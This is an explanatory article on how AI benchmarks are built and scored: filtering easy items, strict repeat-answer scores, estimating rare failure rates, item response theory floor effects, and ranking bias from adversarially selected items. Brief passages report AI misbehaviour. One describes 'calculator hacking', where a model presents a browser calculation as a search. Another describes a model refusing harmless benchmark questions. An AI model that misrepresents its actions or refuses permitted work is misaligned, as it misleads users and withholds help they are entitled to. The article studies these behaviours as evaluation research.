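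The gaps between scores also grew. Qwen2-72B was 1.4 points ahead of Gemma-2-27B, another of the seven models that the researchers used for filtering, on the full ARC and 4.2 points ahead on the filtered version. But its lead was about 49 questions out of 3,530 on the full set and about 46 out of 1,097 on the filtered one, so the filter tripled the gap in percentage points without adding any evidence that it was real. The filter's benefit was that testing took less than a third as many questions.

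Removing easy items did reverse the ranking of two weaker, much smaller models. On the full ARC, Qwen-7B-Chat beat Gemma-7B by 76.4% to 73.8%, a lead of about 92 questions. On the filtered version, it lost by 51.8% to 53.1%. Its whole lead came from items the filter removed, most of which were easy for the strongest models but not for these two.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the filtered tests agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 for ARC but only from 0.764 to 0.776 for MMLU, and it fell slightly for CommonsenseQA. A random selection of the same number of MMLU items gave 0.767. Apart from ARC, the results show little sign that the filtered tests reflect people's preferences better than the originals.

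SMART filtering is also much milder than methods that keep only a model's failures, because an item stays if even one of the seven models gets it wrong or is unsure of it. The results support deleting items that nearly every serious candidate passes, which is different from keeping only those that every candidate fails.

Old labels are a poor guide to which items are hard. Developers often report scores on ARC-Challenge, a part of ARC, because they presume it is difficult. Yet 55.1% of its questions were easy for all seven models. In MMLU, the filter removed 73% of the questions on high school government and politics but only 4% of those on abstract algebra.

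### Simple questions, sixteen correct answers

Some failures are worth finding even if they don't change any ranking. If an assistant misreads an arrow on a diagram, the person following its instructions may connect the wrong pipe, whether or not other assistants would have made the same mistake. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to find failures on tasks that most people can do.

The researchers began with mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of similar kinds. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge. At least one model had to fail it, and failing it had to look absurd for a leading model. They then wrote variants of each question that changed the names, the order of the clauses or the details of a picture but required the same reasoning. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed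 it.

After the human test, 251 families of questions remained. The researchers audited these and dropped 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and similar faults. The final benchmark has 136 families, each with one original question and three variants, making 544 prompts in total. More than half include an image.

Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues scored the results in several ways:

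- pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.
- pass^k is the probability that all k answers are correct.

For k = 4, they calculated these probabilities by imagining a random draw of four from the six answers. If c of the six are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - \frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

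There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If five of the six are correct, five of those 15 choices contain no wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The strictest score, family pass^4, is the probability that sixteen answers to a family, four to each of its four prompts, are all correct. It is calculated by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 values, and the benchmark score is the average over the 136 families. A model gives 24 answers to each family, and a single wrong one reduces that family's score from 100% to 33%.

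If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$). The real models did considerably better than such a calculation predicts.

| Model | pass@1 | Sixteen correct answers if errors were independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
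| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

They did better because a model tends to fail the same prompt repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. Its accuracy was 97.8% on one try, and it got only 97.9% of the prompts right at least once in four tries, because when it failed a prompt once, it almost always failed it again. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

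Failing one prompt, however, barely predicted failure on its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 on single prompts was 93.8%. If the four prompts in a family had been independent, its family score would have been 77.4%, not far below the actual 80.5%. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three prompts together produced only 11 wrong answers. The models could evidently do that kind of reasoning, but something about the one prompt caused most of them to fail. An ordinary test that included only one of the other three prompts would probably have missed the weakness.

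The strict score also spread out models that had scored close together on ordinary accuracy. The top five were within 2.2 percentage points of one another on pass@1 but 11.9 points apart on family pass^4. The margins of error also grew, from about 1.6 points to between 4.3 and 6.4. The gap between the first and fifth models grew by a factor of 5.4 and the uncertainty in that gap by a factor of about 3.4, so strict scoring separated the models better, but by less than the raw gap suggests.

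A low strict score doesn't always mean that a model made mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless, and this lowered the model's family pass^4 by 4.4 points.

The benchmark also showed which faults extra reasoning could fix. About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. An average over mostly easy items would have made that contrast hard to see.

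We don't know whether people are more reliable than these models, because the human raters answered the 136 original questions only once each, with no variants. They got 90.8% right. If their errors were independent, they would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time, but nobody has measured the real figure. The strict score still matters to a company that wants to automate a job with many steps, because one misread chart can make every later step wrong.

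### From rare failures to failure rates

A family pass^4 of 92.4% doesn't measure how often users will see a mistake, because the prompts come from a search for failures. Ordinary sampling could measure this, but it takes a very large number of tries when failures are rare. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 tries. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million tries.

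Hard cases can let a tester measure a rare failure with far fewer examples, as long as the tester knows how common those cases are. In the pharmacy chatbot example, one message in 10,000 gives a child's weight in pounds. If the tester collects 500 such messages and the chatbot gets 50 of them wrong, its failure rate on them is 10%, so the mistake will occur about once in 100,000 messages of all kinds. A random sample would need about 5 million messages to include 50 of these failures.

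Kim and colleagues automated this idea for school math problems. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with blanks and filled the blanks in different ways to make about 100,000 versions. In one problem, a juggler has some golf balls and a fraction of them are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running with low reasoning effort, made 82% of its errors when that fraction was 2/7. In one answer it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

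Their program first samples all versions equally, then looks for values that the failures have in common and samples those more often. After several rounds, most of its tests are on versions likely to cause failures. To recover the true failure rate, it gives each failure a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of choosing this version in an even sample}}{\text{probability of choosing it in the new sample}}$$

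If the program chooses a version 50 times as often as an even sample would, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than even sampling for the same precision. On another problem, it showed that two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b (0.0614% of the time compared with 0.0254%).

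These rates are for majority votes among 16 answers, and they assume that every version of a problem is equally common. Real users don't ask every version equally often, and nobody can list everything they might ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts with that margin of error are accurate enough to give a warning but too rough to rank two similar models.

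Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut each one off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used another model to check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the newer model's release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the actual ones.

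They also tried to make predictions from prompts that had caused misbehavior before. They applied both methods to 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from the replayed conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 cases, while those from the earlier prompts got it right in seven, about as many as guessing would. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result is a strong reason not to use a collection of past failures to forecast how often a new model will fail.

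For GPT-5.4, the replay method was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories than assuming no change from the previous model. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

Replaying conversations also can't measure the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replayed ones, so OpenAI still tests its models on prompts that people have written or chosen to make them fail.

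## Why items that are too hard cannot separate good from great

A test has a floor effect when two systems both fail nearly every item, leaving their scores too close to zero, or to chance, to tell them apart. Item response theory, a statistical method from school and aptitude testing, lets a tester calculate how far an item's difficulty can exceed a system's ability before the item stops being useful.

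### Systems and items on one scale

A raw score depends on both the system and the questions, as with the Vietnamese exams. Item response theory pulls the two apart. Each system has a position on a scale, its ability θ, and each item has a position on the same scale, its difficulty b. The chance that a system passes an item depends on the distance between them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use this formula:

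$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

If a system's ability equals the item's difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of passing. The other parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. When a is 1, a system one unit above the item passes 73% of the time, and a system one unit below it passes 27%. When a is 3, those figures are 95% and 5%.

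Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a program estimates them together by finding the values that best fit a table of which systems passed which items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for 192 language models and about 5,000 items from eight safety tests, where "ability" meant a tendency to give the response the test rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. The items' discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each test.

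If every system fails an item, the results show that it is hard but not how hard, so its estimated difficulty grows without limit unless the statistician adds a constraint. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added constraints and also removed items on which all the models got the same result.

The formula simplifies by assuming that one number can describe a system. On the eight safety tests, a single underlying ability accounted for 47% of the variation between models, and three abilities together accounted for 77%. But the assumption favors hard items, because it implies that the better system always has a better chance of getting them right. If hard items fail to separate systems even under this assumption, the failure can't be explained by their measuring some other skill.

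### Why an even chance is the most informative

Item information measures how much one item's result narrows the estimate of a system's ability. It weighs the effect of ability on the result against the effect of luck. A small increase in ability raises the chance of passing at a rate of $aP(1-P)$, which is the slope of the curve. Luck gives a single pass-or-fail result a variance of $P(1-P)$. Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

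$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

The information is largest when the pass rate P is one half, where $P(1-P)$ is 0.25. At a pass rate of 10% it is 0.09, and at 1% it is about 0.01. Scores vary less by chance near zero, just as they do near 100%, because a system that nearly always fails gets nearly the same score every time. But the slope shrinks in the same proportion as the variance, and the formula squares the slope, so the information also falls toward zero.

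The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five items that a system passes half the time, each with a discrimination of 1, provide 6.25 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.4. If the system passes each item only 1% of the time, a test needs about 630 items to reach the same standard error.

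Raising an item's discrimination, a, makes it more informative about systems near its difficulty and less informative about systems far from it. Doubling a from 1 to 2 more than triples the information for a system half a unit below the item. For a system six units below, it cuts the information to about a hundredth, because failure becomes even closer to certain.

### Four systems and 200 items

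Suppose there are four systems called Bad, Mediocre, Good and Great, with abilities of −2, 0, 2 and 3. Each takes a test of 200 items that all have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1. The table gives the number of items each system can expect to pass at four levels of difficulty. The last column is the number of items needed for the gap between Good and Great to equal two standard errors, which is:

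$$n = \frac{4\,[P_G(1-P_G) + P_H(1-P_H)]}{(P_H - P_G)^2}$$

$P_G$ is Good's chance of passing an item and $P_H$ is Great's.

| Difficulty b | Bad | Mediocre | Good | Great | Items needed to separate Good and Great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 146 | 191 | 198.7 | 199.5 | About 2,050 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 15 | 76 | 124 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 24 | 117 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 1.3 | About 2,050 |

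Items with a difficulty of 2.5 lie exactly between Good and Great, which pass 38% and 62% of them. On 200 such items, Great scores higher almost every time. On 200 items with a difficulty of 8, Great scores higher only about 58% of the time. The two tie 28% of the time, usually at zero, and Good scores higher the other 14%.

Moving from 2.5 to 8 shrinks the gap between the two pass rates by a factor of 58, from 24.5 percentage points to 0.42, while the noise shrinks only by a factor of seven. The gap is therefore about eight times smaller relative to the noise, and since precision grows with the square root of the number of items, the test needs about 65 times as many. Two standard errors is also a lenient standard, because the test would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time. Reaching the 80% power that Card and colleagues use would take almost twice as many items in every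 row.

Hard items do increase the relative difference between the two systems. Great's expected score is 2.7 times Good's at a difficulty of 8, compared with only 1.6 times at 2.5. But on a test of ordinary length, the larger ratio depends on one or two correct answers. A tester with several thousand such items could rely on it. Asking the same 200 items ten times each is a substitute only if a model's results vary between attempts, and a model that fails an item once often fails it every time.

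Items at −3, in the first row of the table, are as far below the midpoint between Good and Great as items at 8 are above it, so it also takes about 2,050 of them to separate the two systems. Replacing a saturated test with one at a difficulty of 8 would therefore exchange a ceiling effect for an equally bad floor effect. The new test would also lose the easy items' ability to separate Bad from Mediocre (146 to 191), because all four systems score about zero at 8.

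### Guessing makes the floor worse

The three-parameter formula adds the chance level, written c, which is 0.25 for a four-option question:

$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The curve now starts at c instead of zero. On four-option questions, Good's pass rate at a difficulty of 8 is 25.19% and Great's is 25.50%. Guessing cuts the gap between them by a quarter, from 0.42 percentage points to 0.32. Its larger effect is to add noise. Without guessing, nearly every result at this difficulty is a failure, so luck hardly matters, but with guessing, every item adds as much randomness as a blind pick among four options.

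| Difficulty b | Items needed without guessing | Items needed with a 25% chance level |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | About 2,050 | About 2,730 |
| 2.5 | 32 | 54 |
| 5 | 117 | About 590 |
| 8 | About 2,050 | About 151,000 |

On 200 four-option items at a difficulty of 8, Great beats Good about 51% of the time and loses about 45% of the time, which is close to chance. Guessing hardly affects the easy items, because a system that knows nearly all the answers seldom guesses. So a multiple-choice format weakens a hard test much more than an easy one.

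Free-text answers largely avoid the problem of guessing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried adding a guessing parameter to the statistical models for their eight safety tests. It improved the fit for only one test on one of their two criteria for comparing models, and never justified the extra complexity on the other. This is probably because the AI systems wrote their own responses instead of choosing from a list.

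### When only the worst result counts

A scoring rule can also produce a floor. Suppose a system's score is its single worst result, so that it scores 1 if it passes every item and 0 if it fails any. Counting passes on ten items at a difficulty of 2.5 separates the four systems fairly well: on average, Great passes 6.2, Good 3.8, Mediocre 0.8 and Bad 0.1. But Great passes all ten less than 1% of the time ($0.622^{10} \approx 0.009$), and the others practically never do, so under the worst-result rule all four almost always tie at zero.

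The chance of a perfect score also depends on the length of the test. A system that passes 99.9% of items has a 90% chance of a perfect score on 100 items, a 37% chance on 1,000 and almost none on 10,000. A developer could therefore improve its chance of a perfect score by running a shorter test, without changing the system.

In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues report that 12 representative models scored from 18.6% to 92.4% on family pass^4, which requires sixteen correct answers to each family of questions. Even the best model failed somewhere, so all 12 would have tied at zero if each had been scored by its worst result on the whole benchmark.

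The rule makes sense as a condition for release. If one wrong answer could kill a patient, a hospital may reasonably reject any system that gives one in testing, and it doesn't need to know which rejected system was closer to passing. But the rule only sorts systems into passes and failures, and can't rank the systems within either group.

Applying the rule within each task and then averaging over many tasks avoids most of the problem. On FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 coding tasks from the company Cognition, an attempt scores zero if it fails any check that would stop a maintainer from accepting the code. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) still measured scores from 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 down to 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open model.

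### Humanity's Last Exam at launch

The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were close to a floor. Phan and colleagues tested six models on the full set of questions when they released it in early 2025:

| Model | Accuracy at launch |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% |
| o1 | 8.0% |

They also tested two models that could not read images on the text questions alone, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%.

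About 24% of the questions were multiple choice with at least five options. If they all had exactly five, a program that picked options at random and left the rest of the test blank would have scored about 4.8% overall. Four of the six models scored less than that. They could fall below chance because the organisers had removed questions that leading models answered correctly, including by luck.

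Grok 2's small lead over GPT-4o supports Phan and colleagues' warning about small changes near zero. The lead was about eight questions out of 2,500, or 0.3 percentage points, which is less than its standard error of nearly 0.5 points. By contrast, o1 led GPT-4o by more than 130 questions, too many to attribute to chance in which questions were sampled. A test with 2,500 questions can therefore detect a large difference even when scores are near zero.

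### Thirty-eight tasks that almost nothing passed

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger floor effect, on far fewer items. It tested AI agents on computer work from 55 professional fields. Experts supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks. One example is moving a running cheetah from one video into another race video, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colors.

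The public tasks are divided into three tiers, and about 30 combinations of a model with agent software (the program that lets the model operate a computer) were tested on them. The hardest tier has 38 tasks. Four combinations passed one task each (2.6%), and the others passed none. The table shows six of the combinations. The partial-credit score, out of 100, gives credit for the parts of a task a system got right.

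| Agent software and model | Pass rate, all tiers | Pass rate, hardest tier | Partial credit, hardest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 0% | 11.2 |
| ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 2.6% | 12.8 |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Droid with GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 2.6% | 11.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 0% | 0.0 |
| OpenClaw with Grok 4.3 | 4.3% | 0% | 2.3 |

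If we ranked by pass rate on the hardest tier alone, the best combination overall would tie with the worst at zero, and both would rank below Droid with GPT-5.5. These zeros also leave a lot of uncertainty about a system's true pass rate, because a system that would pass 7% of such tasks in the long run would still fail all 38 about 6% of the time.

One run through the tier's 38 tasks with Claude Code and Claude Fable 5 cost $840 and took 70 hours, but it gave little information because the system passed none of them.

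Giving partial credit for the same attempts recovered some of the lost differences. Scores on the hardest tier ranged from 0 to 12.8, and the combinations that used GPT-5.5 all scored between 10.7 and 12.8. Where the researchers repeated runs, scores typically varied by one or two points. With that much variation, the scores can distinguish GPT-5.5 in Codex from Grok 4.3, but not from GPT-5.5 in Droid.

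Sun and colleagues recommend the hardest tier for occasional milestone tests and say that it anchors the benchmark's "long-term headroom". They don't present it as a tool for ranking today's agents. For short-term competition they suggest the easiest tier, on which the best pass rate was 38.1%. This fits the formula, since those tasks were much closer to the agents' own level.

### Items for systems that don't exist yet

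The best argument for including items that no current system can pass is that systems improve while an item's difficulty stays fixed. An item that is useless for ranking this year's models may be ideal for ranking those of two years from now. The top scores on Humanity's Last Exam are good evidence for this.

| Date | Questions | Best score | Second-best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original exam | o1, 8.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 6.6% |
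| January 2026 | Original exam | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 38.3% | GPT-5, 25.3% |
| August 2026 | Original exam | Claude Fable 5, 55.5% | Claude Opus 5, 54.9% |
| October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | GPT-6 Astra, 64% |

The January figures come from the University of Sydney. That month *Nature* published the journal version of the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and by then the leading score was about 14 times GPT-4o's score at launch. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was only slightly too early. The August scores are also for the original questions. The October scores are for HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organisers, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

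As models improved, questions that had all looked equally impossible turned out to differ greatly in difficulty. A Stanford laboratory has published item-by-item results for 19 systems on 1,792 of Phan and colleagues' questions. The laboratory shows six examples from across the range, three with a solve rate of 0% and the others with rates of 44%, 78% and 100%. Some of these rates may rest on very few systems, because the table has results for only 39% of the possible system-question pairs.

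HLE-Diamond now contains many questions near the level of the leading models. Half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but on knowledge Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. The four-point gap in their overall scores therefore came entirely from the knowledge questions, which each model passed about half the time.

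Systems can take a long time to improve enough for such items to separate them. If all the questions on the original exam had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the rise from 8% to 55.5% would correspond to about 2.7 units of ability in roughly a year and a half. At that pace, Great would take nearly three years to gain the five units it needs for an even chance of answering an item of difficulty 8 correctly. It could take longer, because the organisers had used o1 to screen the questions, which lowered the starting score and made the rise look larger. The items also have to stay out of training data all that time, which is why Sun and colleagues released only about a tenth of their tasks to the public.

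Scores on Agents' Last Exam already have less room to rise. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, which uses a revised version with 122 public tasks, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a pass rate of 45.9%, compared with 24.0% for the best combination on the first version. The leaderboard doesn't give separate results for the hardest tier. The next three entries are within four tasks of the leader, so the test as a whole has items at the right level but too few to rank the top four.

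A test can include items too hard for current systems and still rank those systems, if it also has many items they have a chance of solving. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a set of 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once but little specialist knowledge. In one problem, the system sees a letter dated 1955 and must say where the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced in 1963, so the letter is probably a fake and the meeting probably never happened.

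Patel and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every problem and the ability of each model at various settings for how long it reasons. The highest ability was about 1.63. The middle 90% of the problems ranged in difficulty from −3.3 to 10.3, and the hardest reached 14.9. Because many problems were above the best model's ability, they conclude that the benchmark is far from saturated. The models' estimated abilities still spanned about three units, with typical margins of error of only 0.05.

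The very high difficulty values are not directly comparable with the 8 in the worked example, because GIM gives partial credit on most problems and Patel and colleagues therefore fitted a model of partial scores instead of the pass-or-fail curve. If every system scores zero on a problem, its score doesn't rise with ability, so fitting this model pushes the problem's discrimination towards zero and its difficulty towards infinity. Since each problem's weight depends on its discrimination, such a problem has almost no influence on the ranking until some system begins to make progress on it. It still costs a fair amount of money, because each problem took about 11 hours of expert work to write and check.

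This reply justifies including some very hard items in a test, but not relying on them to compare today's systems. Hard items rank two systems well when their difficulty lies between the systems' abilities, and poorly when it lies far above both. How hard the items are for people does not matter. CritPt v2, for example, consists of 70 research-level physics questions. For its index, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72%, GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, Claude Opus 5.5 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%.

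These questions are the right difficulty for comparing such models, but there are only 40 of them. With one attempt per question, the 11-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is only about one standard error. For that gap to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 145 questions of the same kind.

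## How selecting a model's failures distorts the ranking

The formulas in the previous section imply that a better system is more likely to pass any item, however hard. That stops being true when builders pick the items from one model's mistakes. Those items are hard for that model and often for models like it, but a weaker model with different faults may pass many of them.

### Zero by construction

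A model scores 0% on a test made of its own failures if it gives the same answers again. In a 2022 talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman points out that this is true of any model that ever makes a mistake. People make mistakes too, so the same method could produce a test on which they score 0%.

When a test set keeps only the items that one model failed, every other model's score depends on how many of those failures it shares. Suppose that models A, B and C answer 1,000 items. A and B each get 200 wrong, 100 of them in common. C gets 300 wrong, but its errors are unrelated to those of A and B, so it fails 30% of the items that each of them fails. The test's builder keeps only the 200 items that A failed.

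| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 items | Correct answers on A's 200 failures | Score on A's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 100 | 50% |
| C | 70% | 140 | 70% |

The weakest model comes first, and two equally accurate models end up 50 points apart. For any model M, the score on A's failures is

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of all items that both M and A fail}}{\text{share of all items that A fails}}$$

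For B this is 1 − 0.10/0.20, and for C it is 1 − 0.06/0.20. The formula doesn't include the items that A got right, so if B's developers fixed the 100 mistakes that B doesn't share with A, B's accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, but its score on this test would stay at 50%.

If B's errors were also unrelated to A's, A's failures would be like a random sample of questions for B and C. B would score 80% and C 70%, and only A would be ranked wrongly. The test ranks the other models in the wrong order when some of them share more of A's errors than others do.

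Some pairs of real models share more errors than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to MMLU's four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between accurate models even when they came from different companies.

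These figures measure how often two models make the same wrong choice, not how often they fail the same question, so they can't be used directly in the formula. But they suggest that a test built from a strong model's failures will penalize other strong models more than weak ones.

### BERT and RoBERTa trade places

AdversarialQA shows the effect in real systems. It has three test sets, each written to beat a different model. Bartolo and colleagues trained ten new copies of each of these models on SQuAD, an older set of reading-comprehension questions that people wrote without trying to beat a model. The table gives the average F1 scores.

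| Test set | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no adversary | 70.1 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Written against BiDAF | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| Written against BERT | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 |

RoBERTa scores 3.8 points higher than BERT on the questions written against BiDAF and 7.6 points higher on those written against BERT, but 2.2 points lower on those written against RoBERTa itself. Scores varied by only about a point between separately trained copies of the same model, so random variation in training can't explain the reversal. However, all the copies answered the same 1,000 questions, so this variation doesn't show how much the scores depend on which questions were chosen.

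The penalty would have been much larger for the original models that the question writers were trying to beat. The copy of RoBERTa they used scored only 5.9 on the set written against it.

BiDAF came last on every set, so building a test set from a stronger model's failures doesn't always raise a much weaker model's rank. BiDAF probably failed most of the questions that BERT and RoBERTa failed, and many that they got right. In the worked example, C came first because its errors were unrelated to A's.

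### Eighteen adversaries, eighteen contestants

Phang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2021, with 18 language models of between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used each model both as an adversary, whose failures selected the test questions, and as one of the models being tested. They used four datasets: SNLI; MNLI, an NLI dataset that covers more kinds of text than SNLI; Cosmos; and SocialIQA, which has multiple-choice questions about social situations.

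For each adversary, the researchers first trained a copy on a small part of the training data (10% for the two NLI datasets and 5,000 items for the others). AFLite, the filter that removes predictable items, then used that copy's numerical representations to cut down the test set. Fully trained versions of all 18 models answered the remaining items. These versions were trained separately from the copies that did the filtering, so if a model did badly on a test set filtered by its own copy, the cause had to be something the two shared, such as the base model both started from.

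Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set. When the strongest adversary, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, filtered that set, no model scored above 45%. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. On the two NLI datasets, strong adversaries badly disrupted it. On Cosmos and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

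Phang and colleagues checked how each model's rank changed when its own base model did the filtering. Nearly every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places out of 18, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

Some of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversaries got stronger, much as C did in the worked example. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak adversary relies on the same rules, so its filter keeps the items where those rules fail. A stronger adversary gets those items right, so its filter removes them, and the weak models are no longer tested on items they would tend to get wrong.

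The filter also favored items on which people disagreed. Five people had labeled each item in the MNLI test set, and their average agreement was 88.5%. Among the items that survived the strongest adversary, it was 73.2%, so the ranking depended more on questions with disputable answers.

### Bias or noise?

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. The first is that the filter selects for the adversary's particular weaknesses, which biases the test against models that resemble it. The second is that if a strong filter leaves mostly items that no model can handle, all the scores end up near chance and their order is noise.

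Noise could have affected the ranking on MNLI. With the strongest adversaries, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, an average gap of 0.6 points between adjacent models. If 1,000 items survived the filter, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The top four models were also nearly tied before filtering, at 90.2% to 90.8%. On Cosmos, the same four were further apart, at 83.2% to 87.6%, and scores stayed well above chance, which may be why the order held up better.

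Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' answers. Where the judges' scores were close together, small differences in score produced large changes in rank.

Noise alone can't explain why models did so badly on test sets filtered by their own base models. Random shuffling would raise models near the bottom of the ranking more often than it would lower them, but none of these models rose.

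Adversarial NLI provides more evidence of bias. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on items that crowdworkers had written to fool BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance, which means that the items led it to the wrong answer. This happened even though the crowdworkers had faced a different RoBERTa, which had also trained on items from earlier rounds.

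So selecting a model's failures also penalizes related models. Phang and colleagues are cautious about how far this extends to tests that people write, because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries for such tests. It's also unclear whether bias explains the changes in ranking among models unrelated to the adversary.

One way to tell whether noise or bias changed the ranking would be to split the surviving items into two random halves and rank the models on each. If noise is responsible, the two rankings will differ from each other about as much as they differ from the ranking on the full test set. If bias is responsible, they will largely agree, and both will differ from the full ranking. Using more items would also help, since it reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. Phang and colleagues repeated each filter several times with different random choices, but they reported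 the averages, so we can't tell how well any one ranking repeats.

### Different without being better

A biased ranking also gives developers the wrong incentive. Bowman and Dahl argue that a model can top the leaderboard of such a test by making fewer errors than the adversary (the model whose failures were selected) or by making different ones. The test contains no items that the adversary got right, so new errors on those items go unnoticed.

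In the extreme case, a program could answer each yes/no question with the opposite of model A's answer. If A scores 80% on the full test, the program would score 20% on it but 100% on the questions A got wrong.

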